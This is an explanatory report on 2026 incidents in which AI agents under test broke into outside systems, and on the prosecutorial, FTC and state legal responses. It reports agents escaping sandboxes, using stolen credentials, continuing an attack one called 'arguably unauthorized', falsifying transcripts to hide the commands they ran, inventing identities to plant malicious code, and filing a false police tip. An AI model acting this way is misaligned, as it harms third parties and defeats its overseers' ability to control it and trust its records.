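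Meta confirmed a similar case in August, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google disclosed Gemini's three break-ins in September, about four months after they happened.

Outsiders found several of OpenAI's other incidents before the company acknowledged them, including activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role in the RubyGems case only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it.

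The most serious of the later disclosures involved the Australian government. In June, OpenAI agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, though they did not access anyone's medical records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in September and called it "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI apologised on 29 September and admitted that it should have told the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

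Government testers have also seen this behaviour in their own tests, so a developer's inexperience with such tests does not fully explain it. Mugglehead reports that British researchers found agents taking unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 test runs, most of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, a model invented several identities and contacted real people to try to get malicious code into a widely used software project, but the researchers stopped it before it succeeded.

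### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Two of Anthropic's incidents involved no hacking. In one, a test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene.

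| Incident | Who found it | When officials learned of it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Probably by 16 July | The FBI received a report and declined to comment |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | Almost three months later | The prime minister disclosed it |
| Visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | Anthropic | 8 October | The State Department said it had processed none of them |
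| False homicide tip, 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 7 October | Police checked their records, met the company and criticised it |

The police website had marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the department as calling the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed, and the company then took nine days to tell the police.

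*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic informed each agency involved and briefed the White House. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then announced that all AI companies must report such incidents, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Officials reacted much faster than they had to the Hugging Face break-in, although the forms did far less harm. One likely reason for the speed is that this time the government's own websites were involved.

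### What was new for investigators

On 16 July, Hugging Face still assumed that an attacker was behind the break-in, using either a commercial model whose safeguards they had defeated or an open-weight model without safeguards. The break-in actually came from a test at an American developer. Schneier, a security expert, thinks it would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For several days, Hugging Face's public account did not rule out a Chinese company's model.

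Much of the ordinary detective work still applied. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the intruder's speed and autonomy were new but its moves were familiar. Hugging Face says it reconstructed the attack in hours. But the FBI's usual ways of disrupting an attacker, such as arrests and server seizures, make little sense when the attacker is a test its operator can switch off. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests after the 19 July alert and had halted all training and use of the main model involved by 25 July.

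OpenAI's admission was also unusual, because few hackers announce what they did within two days of learning that someone has noticed. It spared investigators what might have been a long search and gave Hugging Face the attacker's account of what happened. The RubyGems and Australian cases show that investigators cannot rely on such admissions, since a company can disclose only what it has found and may be late to tell the people affected.

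The evidence is harder to deal with because Hugging Face had a record of what the agents did on its servers, but OpenAI had the records of why they did it and of what its own employees knew. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the warning signs of May and June and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network. METR later got broader terms from Anthropic for Anthropic's own incidents. According to Anthropic, the agreement runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information.

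Even complete access would not have made the records easy to use. The agents had developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and the investigators found altered passages in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents, which sometimes missed evidence or made confident errors. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation" (Basu, 2026, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*). A prosecutor would have trouble presenting such findings to a jury unless people had checked them thoroughly.

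Some evidence exists outside OpenAI. Wiedermann-Moeller found the May probing without access to the company's internal records, and Hugging Face had its own logs. Police with a warrant could also demand more than OpenAI chose to show METR and Redwood, but they would still depend heavily on the company to explain what the records meant.

### "Rogue AI" or a human decision?

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, some experts objected to the idea that an AI had gone rogue. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that this description treats software like a person and draws blame away from OpenAI. He said that people had decided to turn off the safeguards and that, in his view, the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, considered the attack almost entirely self-directed and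 called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's hacking. The Korea Times published both comments in July, a month before the detailed reports appeared.

Those reports count against Cools's claim about instructions. OpenAI had told the agents to attack test software. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face in its logged reasoning as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but continued. A few of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

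But Cools was right that people had made choices that mattered, and they had made more of them than he could have known. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. It then gave its agents a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and nearly all the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Staff let the test continue after the alert in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signals and failed to act on others. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment (the model's tendency to do what its developers intend) as of security.

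"Rogue" fairly describes what the agents did at Hugging Face, though it doesn't explain how they were able to do it. It fits Anthropic's break-ins less well, because the instructions wrongly told the models that nothing around them was real. Anthropic still faulted the models for disregarding evidence that they were on the real internet and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. The word hardly fits the homicide tip, which looks more like the result of careless instructions than an escape from control. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

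Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate homeland security subcommittee, calls the AI agents rogue but still blames OpenAI's managers. On 9 September he opened an inquiry with a letter to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. He also complained that the outside investigators could not question the model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

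The record supports part of Hawley's accusation. Staff knew about the message board by 27 June and let the test run. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion at Hugging Face while it was happening, and METR and Redwood did not determine when the company became aware of the agents' unauthorised behaviour. Hawley asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind managers' decisions by 1 October, which could show whether anyone knew at the time. OpenAI responded publicly by referring to its own investigation and report.

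Hawley also asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). In August, Schneier had already asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that disabled thousands of computers after a graduate student released it in 1988. The student was convicted, but he had released the program himself, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of a test meant to contain them.

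## Can an AI company be prosecuted for what its model does?

American prosecutors regularly charge companies with crimes, and no law exempts AI developers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did much of what the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids. But offences under the CFAA depend on what a person knew or intended, and nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. A conviction looks unlikely on present evidence, and senior officials have given little sign that they want to prosecute.

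### Five hacking offences

The CFAA covers "protected computers", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. Five of its offences could matter to an AI company. The table is based on the official code (GovInfo, 2014), except for the entry on § 1030(a)(2), which is based on a law firm's analysis (Mondaq, 2026).

| Provision | State of mind about getting in | What else prosecutors must prove |
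|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation | The intruder obtained information |
| (a)(4) | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | The access furthered the fraud and yielded something of value |
| (a)(5)(A) | No access needed, but the defendant must knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Reckless damage |
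| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage and loss, whatever the defendant thought about either |

The simplest charge over the Hugging Face break-in would be under section (a)(2) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which doesn't require damage. The agents obtained information by downloading four private code repositories, and their access was unauthorized because they used stolen credentials. If an OpenAI engineer had done this by hand, prosecutors would have a fairly easy case. But the engineers had told the agents to attack test software in a sandbox, so a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

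The fraud offence, (a)(4), fits less well because the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored its own test. They deceived Hugging Face's systems by using other people's credentials, but if they were cheating anyone for gain, it was OpenAI.

In one respect, (a)(5)(A) looks more promising, because it does not mention access and OpenAI's staff did knowingly start the agents. But the staff would also have to have intended the damage, and there is no sign that they did.

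Even whether there was damage would be open to dispute under the last two offences. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for (a)(5)(B), which federal judges in the western states can read to jurors, describes damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Running unauthorised code on 41 of Hugging Face's processing units comes closer to impairment than copying a file, which leaves the original unchanged. What Hugging Face spent on its response would probably count as "loss", but (a)(5)(C) also requires damage.

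### Does reckless testing count?

The law firm writing on Mondaq thinks prosecutors could use (a)(5)(B). OpenAI took models that were good at hacking, told them to exploit software flaws, reduced their safeguards and left one link from the sandbox to the outside through another company's software. A prosecutor could call that reckless disregard of a known risk.

The firm wrote in the week of Anthropic's disclosure. OpenAI's technical report, which came out about a month later, strengthened the accusation of recklessness by showing that staff had seen warning signs in May and June and let the testing go on. In a letter to OpenAI quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), Senator Hawley called the test and the company's reported failure to respond to it "reckless".

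In (a)(5)(B), though, the recklessness concerns the damage. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, jurors must find that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation before considering whether the defendant recklessly caused damage as a result. A developer that contains its agents badly is reckless about whether they gain access, and the CFAA has no offence of reckless access. Congress chose to exclude it in 1986, when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence that is now (a)(2) so that careless or mistaken entry would not be a federal crime.

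Neither of the court cases that the firm cites closes this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of the student who released the Morris worm. He had not meant to disable anything, but he had written the program to get into other people's computers. *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) was a civil suit over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a vehicle's system. The judge found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent, but in that case Porsche had chosen to send the update. Both defendants intended the access but not the harm, which is what (a)(5)(B) covers. So far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's staff intended neither the access nor the harm.

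A prosecutor might reply that conduct that began as carelessness can become intentional. If managers know that agents keep escaping and breaking into other companies, and restart them anyway, a jury might infer that they had accepted the break-ins as part of the test. If OpenAI's account of how little its leaders knew in early July is right, the published record does not show that kind of knowledge. An internal message showing that someone saw the agents inside Hugging Face on 12 July and left them running would strengthen the case considerably, because from then on that person would have been choosing to let the access continue.

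Anthropic's break-ins would be even harder to prosecute. Misconfiguring a test might be negligent, but it is very different from intending to enter a real company's computers.

Another law firm's note, also on Mondaq (2026), says that when an autonomous system breaks in, prosecutors may struggle to prove that a person gained access, even before they get to intent. That is a problem because the CFAA's offences apply to "whoever" gains access. The note is mainly about criminals who use an AI to attack a target, and it suggests charging them under § 1028, the identity-fraud law, if they gave the AI account credentials or helped it get in through their prompts. That approach would not help much against OpenAI, because its agents found and used credentials that nobody had told them to take.

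### Whose intention counts?

To convict a company, prosecutors normally need to show that someone inside it committed the crime. A corporation is guilty of a federal crime if an employee or other agent commits it while doing the company's work and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this basic rule in 1909, in a case about illegal railway rebates. A company can be guilty even if it had told the employee not to do it.

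Knowledge in a large company is often spread over several people. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. A prosecutor could use this reasoning against OpenAI, where the on-call staff knew about the message board and the leaders handling the later failure apparently did not. But their combined knowledge would still be only that the agents were getting out of their sandboxes. Other courts have been reluctant to find criminal intent by combining the innocent intentions of several employees.

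None of this law was written for AI agents. In the legal rule, an "agent" is a person or organisation that has agreed to act for another, and courts generally treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. If the rule did cover AI agents, OpenAI's logs would come close to a confession, because they show that one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then continued.

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, doubts that prosecutors can overcome this obstacle. He said an agent's apparent intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (*AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, September 2026).

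As a result, a company can face charges if a human tester it employs breaks into another business to finish an assignment, but probably not if its software does the same thing for the same purpose. As developers hand more of their work to agents, this gap will cover more of what is done in their name.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, gave the Los Angeles Times a different comparison, saying that a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, whatever the owner intended. He was not sure that AI models are as dangerous as a tiger in an unlocked cage, but he thought the comparison was a decent way to approach the question.

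His comparison suits civil law better than criminal law, since courts often make careless people pay for harm they did not intend. The CFAA lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the act. A company such as Hugging Face suing under it would therefore face the same question about intentional access, although it would not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

### The Perplexity ruling

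In a case about who "accesses" a website when an AI agent visits it, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled against Amazon on 4 August 2026. It vacated a preliminary injunction that had kept the AI browser of Perplexity, an AI search company, off Amazon's shopping site. The judges said that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the CFAA or a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes their reason: it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers".

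The ruling matters to AI companies because the question was new, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the court answered it only on the facts presented. Perplexity's assistant took screenshots of the user's browser, sent them to the company's servers and received instructions on how to move around Amazon's site. The assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from its user, according to a passage reproduced on ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website on AI litigation.

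No customer sent the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI both built and ran them, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling could even count against the company if whoever runs an agent is the one who gains access. OpenAI's lawyers would answer that Perplexity's users had asked to go to Amazon, whereas nobody at OpenAI had asked for Hugging Face. The court did not have to consider an agent that chose its own target. It was also ruling at an early stage of a civil case, on whether Amazon would probably win.

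Cooley sees some possible protection here for AI developers. That reading seems right for products that customers direct, and it may lead prosecutors to look first at the customer when someone uses an agent to break into a computer. It offers much less guidance on a developer's own tests.

### What the FBI and the Justice Department have said

Hawley questioned FBI director Kash Patel about the break-ins at a congressional hearing in September. Patel called the issue "the new frontier" but said the FBI had to use its resources on people who create models that go rogue "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He said the FBI could not punish people who "created something lawfully and then a criminal took it and changed it".

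The Hugging Face case fits neither description. OpenAI did not build its models to commit crimes, and no outside criminal altered them. But Patel was talking about priorities, and did not say that the law protects a developer whose test gets out of control. A later director could set different priorities without a change in the law.

Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said that the Justice Department did not plan to regulate AI but would investigate anyone connected with AI who broke the criminal law. This commits him to very little, because the dispute is over whether anyone broke it.

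Former prosecutors disagree about whether an AI company could be prosecuted for what its model does. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cyber section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told the Los Angeles Times that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". He said that if an escaped agent did substantial damage, officials would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Raj thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies were doing this intentionally. Sid Mody, a former cybercrime prosecutor at the department, said that the law and the official approach could go "a bunch of different ways".

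Raj has the better argument on the text of the CFAA. Zweiback's point about discretion still matters, because an investigation may harm a company long before a court decides what the law means. Prosecutors could demand internal messages that OpenAI has so far been free to keep private, and those messages might contain the missing evidence of intent.

Executive Order 14409 does not settle the disagreement. Its enforcement priority, as quoted by the second law firm on Mondaq, includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first, but only Congress can create a federal crime, so the order does not change the CFAA's requirements. The first firm still warns that the order and the break-ins together create risks for companies that develop, test or deploy AI agents.

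### The Super Intelligence Task Force

Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force within the Justice Department in a memorandum dated 13 October 2026. The department announced it on 5 November, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The task force is separate from the White House's Super Intelligence Force and replaces an AI task force that Blanche's predecessor, Pam Bondi, had announced in January.

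National Law Review (2026) quotes the six functions that the memorandum gives the new body:

- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement work on AI
- keeping investigations and cases in different offices from getting in each other's way
- recommending enforcement priorities
- acting as the department's main contact with the White House force and, where appropriate, other agencies
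- taking over the earlier task force's work and coordinating civil suits that the department brings
- writing guidance on prosecutions and company compliance, and advising on legislation

The advice on legislation is supposed to favour innovation "without burdensome regulation". The memorandum describes the threat as misuse of AI by foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct". That last phrase could cover a developer that broke the law, but the description is plainly aimed at deliberate wrongdoers.

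The FBI is on the task force but does not lead it. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* lists eight parts of the department that send representatives, including the FBI, the Criminal Division and the National Security Division. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, two senior officials whom Blanche designated, co-lead the task force.

The effect on prosecutors and investigators may mostly be a duty to give notice. If the task force asks, the department's components and US attorneys' offices should notify it when they seek to open an AI-related investigation, and again before they seek charges or finalise a resolution. The FBI is a component of the department, so its agents should presumably give the first notice too.

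The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval, but National Law Review expects the notices to slow investigations. It notes that the department has removed approval requirements for other kinds of cases because they caused delays. The notices also give a company's lawyers someone besides the local US attorney to persuade. If the US attorney in San Francisco wanted to charge an AI company based there, the company could try to persuade officials in Washington before prosecutors filed the charge.

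According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum says that the process should not slow cases down and that prosecutors can skip it in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to the public or a risk of losing evidence. The exception for evidence at risk could be useful against an AI company, since most of the important evidence sits on the company's own servers. Central control also has some merit while the law is this unsettled. If two US attorneys adopted opposite readings of "access", developers would not know what the department considered a crime.

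### The December guidance

On 3 December the Department of Justice published guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. In the announcement, Weiss urged these companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing" (Department of Justice, 2026).

The Justice Department's nine-page memorandum comes close to an official answer on control incidents. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) summarises it as saying that unplanned behaviour by an AI does not by itself create criminal liability, and that prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. The memorandum also says the department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI.

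Wilful blindness means taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming something one believes is very probably true. Courts can treat it as equivalent to knowledge. A developer that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning where its agents had gone would risk being found wilfully blind. The on-call staff who saw OpenAI's message board in June probably would not, because they looked at the warning and misjudged it.

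The guidance also matters because prosecutors weigh a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. They may ask what an AI system had permission to do, which tools the company uses to track risks, and how management learns of incidents. They may give credit for a programme "even if it fails to prevent misconduct", especially if it led to quick repairs and self-reporting. Smalley also quotes the memorandum's warning that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" are not enough to show that a programme works.

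OpenAI would get a mixed result on those questions. Its prompt admission over Hugging Face counts in its favour, but internal warnings did not reach the people who needed them, and the company was slow to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

The law firm that proposed the recklessness theory on Mondaq advises companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including who approved it and which containment measures they relied on. The firm says a documented analysis can be an effective defence. The same document can also help prosecutors, because a careful list of risks is good evidence that the company foresaw them. Companies would still be unwise to keep no records, because the December guidance puts so much weight on being able to explain such decisions.

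No developer has been publicly charged over the break-ins. The FBI had not announced any investigation into them by late September, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the department did not mention one in its December announcement. This is weak evidence that no investigation exists, because federal investigators often work for a long time before outsiders hear about it, and prosecutors generally have five years from an offence to bring charges.

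### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill to change the law, the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October).

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* says that the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

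Operators' liability depends largely on whether the recklessness must be the agent's or a person's. MeriTalk's phrase describes the agent as reckless, but a court would have trouble deciding whether software had consciously ignored a risk. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Hawley's version would fill the gap in (a)(5)(B), because prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone intended the access.

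In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both developer and operator. Under the developer rule, its knowledge that its models could hack would not be in dispute, because it was testing that ability. The case would depend on whether the sandbox and monitoring were reasonable safeguards. Prosecutors could use the agents' earlier escapes to show that the safeguards were not reasonable. But the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not create criminal liability for the break-ins of 2026.

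Hawley supports the bill because he considers an AI agent a product, and he thinks those who make a product recklessly should be held responsible for the harm it causes. He expects developers to train their agents more carefully if they face liability. Murphy said company heads would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatens human existence, but he objected to executives who warn that it does while avoiding responsibility for the damage their products cause.

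The bill faces considerable political obstacles. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation on the grounds that it could hold back American technology. But his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told lawmakers that he opposed giving AI developers a "liability exemption", which he said they were asking for. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

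There are also legal reasons for caution. "Reason to know" is close to a negligence standard, and legislators usually require a guiltier state of mind before they send people to prison. Developers also disagree about what safeguards are reasonable for an agent capable of hacking. But a rule that covered only what a developer actually knew would have a worse flaw, because a company could protect itself by not testing its models for hacking ability. Also covering what the company had reason to know removes most of the advantage of not testing.

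## What can consumer-protection agencies and state attorneys general do?

Consumer-protection officials can sue a company over careless testing or a false safety claim without proving that anyone intended a crime. They also only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than a prosecutor must meet. A civil suit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, by contrast, would still require proof of intent, as a prosecution would.

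State officials were the first to act in public. On 3 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 15 attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including any about earlier intrusions or notes that agents had left for each other. They also told the company to stop prompting its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it had the tests under control. The letter could not compel any of this, but they warned that a court might punish OpenAI for failing to keep evidence.

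Alabama went further on 24 August with a subpoena, announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The FTC confirmed its own investigation five weeks later.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and the FTC needs to satisfy only one.

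Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect which products people buy or how they use them. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Suppose a developer tells customers that it tests dangerous models only in isolated environments, while its staff know that agents keep escaping. The statement is false, and it doesn't matter whether its writer knew about the escapes. Materiality would be harder to prove. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may not care how the company contains its research models, but a business about to give the company's agents access to its own network probably does.

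Vague promises are also hard to sue over. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida's complaint against OpenAI, the first by a state, quotes the company's description of safety as "core to our mission". Courts often treat such language as a boast that nobody relies on. The complaint also quotes an advertisement telling parents that "always-on teen safety protections" are built into ChatGPT, a claim specific enough to check. Florida cites a study in which about 45% of chatbot answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news, but this is weak evidence of whether teenagers are safe.

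The unfairness test applies regardless of what a company has said. Under a definition Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

OpenAI's testing would easily meet the second condition, since people with Hugging Face accounts could hardly protect themselves from a test they didn't know about. On the third, OpenAI could argue that developers use hacking tests to find out which models are dangerous. The FTC could answer that the company would have learned the same thing using a properly sealed sandbox. Substantial injury is the weakest part of the case. The agents took little customer data, and the main victim was a company, although the FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in other cases. The FTC would probably have to rely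 on the words "likely to cause" and argue that tests run this way would eventually do serious damage.

### The FTC investigation

The investigation began before the Hugging Face break-in became public, but accounts differ slightly on when. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) says the FTC launched it earlier in the year. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times report carried in The Indian Express, mentions only "early steps" before OpenAI's July disclosure. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the launch to the summer. A start around June would fit all three accounts. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior FTC official said that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, already had concerns about the companies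 and that the break-in made the matter more urgent.

An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation to the Associated Press (2026) on 30 September, after the New York Post reported it. On 14 October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A civil investigative demand is a form of subpoena that the FTC can issue without a judge's approval. It can require documents, written answers, and testimony under oath. A company that objects can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

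Each FTC demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), which relies on Axios. The FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. These documents would suit a deception case, because investigators could compare what a company advertised on a given date with what its staff knew by then. For example, OpenAI's agents had reached the open internet by 26 May, so any claim about secure testing the company made after that date would be easier to challenge than an earlier one.

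On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* says the agency would not confirm whether it had made the same demand of OpenAI's leaders, though a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. On the same day, Anthropic published its application to sell shares, in which it warned investors that the investigation could be costly and could lead to changes in the design of its models.

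Infobae reported that, by early November, the FTC had not brought a case against either company or given a date for the testimony. An investigation may end without a case. In 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking how it handled personal data and developed its models, and that inquiry apparently produced no lawsuit.

The FTC has not said publicly whether it is investigating METR or only wants it as a witness. METR sells no chatbot and did not run the tests that went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had each brought it in to study their incidents, and its researchers had seen internal records that the companies have not published. The FTC can send a demand to anyone who may have relevant information, even if it does not suspect them of anything, so METR may be only a witness. But the senior official listed METR alongside the developers, and Capelouto and Gold describe it as one of the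 organisations under investigation.

If a company expects the FTC to obtain whatever an outside evaluator writes down, it may give the evaluator less access or ask for fewer written findings. The FTC can demand the underlying records from the company anyway, so turning evaluators away would mainly prevent investigators from getting the evaluators' own conclusions.

### Is existing law enough?

Ferguson thinks the government should use existing laws before asking for new ones. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he objected to describing AI agents as autonomous actors with desires. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that he also thought the FTC's power to act against companies that hide data breaches could apply to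 AI developers. He thought new powers might be worth considering if product-liability and consumer law proved inadequate, but warned against listening only to the established companies about how to regulate them.

Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden and disagrees with Ferguson about much else, takes a similar view of the law. She said there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books", according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*.

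Ferguson's account of the facts is weaker than his account of the law. He said that audit trails had shown the systems carrying out instructions they had been given, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The FTC would not need to prove an instruction under section 5, because the unfair practice could be running the test without adequate containment, whatever the agents then did.

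Section 5 could also make voluntary commitments partly enforceable. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the FTC can act if developers break the promises they made at the White House in September. A company that publicly promises outside evaluation and then skips it may have deceived its customers. But this rewards companies for promising little, or for wording their promises so that nobody can test them.

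Most of the victims in 2026 had bought nothing from the company responsible. Consumer law was designed for buyers, but it can sometimes protect other people too. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld an FTC case against Neovi, whose website let fraudsters print cheques drawn on strangers' bank accounts. The court found that Neovi had unfairly injured consumers, even though the account holders were not its customers. But those people had lost money or spent time recovering it. It would be harder to identify a consumer who suffered that sort of loss because an agent copied Hugging Face's private code.

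In 2024, when he was a commissioner, Ferguson argued for a narrow reading of unfairness in his dissent from an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He said the FTC needed proof of substantial, unavoidable injury and should not penalise a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025 under his chairmanship. OpenAI's lawyers will no doubt quote the dissent, but the cases differ because Rytr's customers would have had to write and post the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

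Consumer-protection law is less suited to national-security harms. A government department is not a consumer, so it would be difficult to apply the unfairness test to the visa forms that an Anthropic model filled in on the State Department's website. It would also be difficult to bring a case over a foreign spy service's theft of model weights, unless the theft exposed customers' data or the company had misdescribed its security. The law allows the FTC to treat established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for its decision, so a danger to national security could only support a case about harm to consumers.

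### Eight states sue over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, in what the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) called the first such case by a state. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) says "at least eight" but names the same eight, and in December Taylor, Friedman and Matelis' *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026) gave the number as eight. California sued in November, bringing the total to at least ten.

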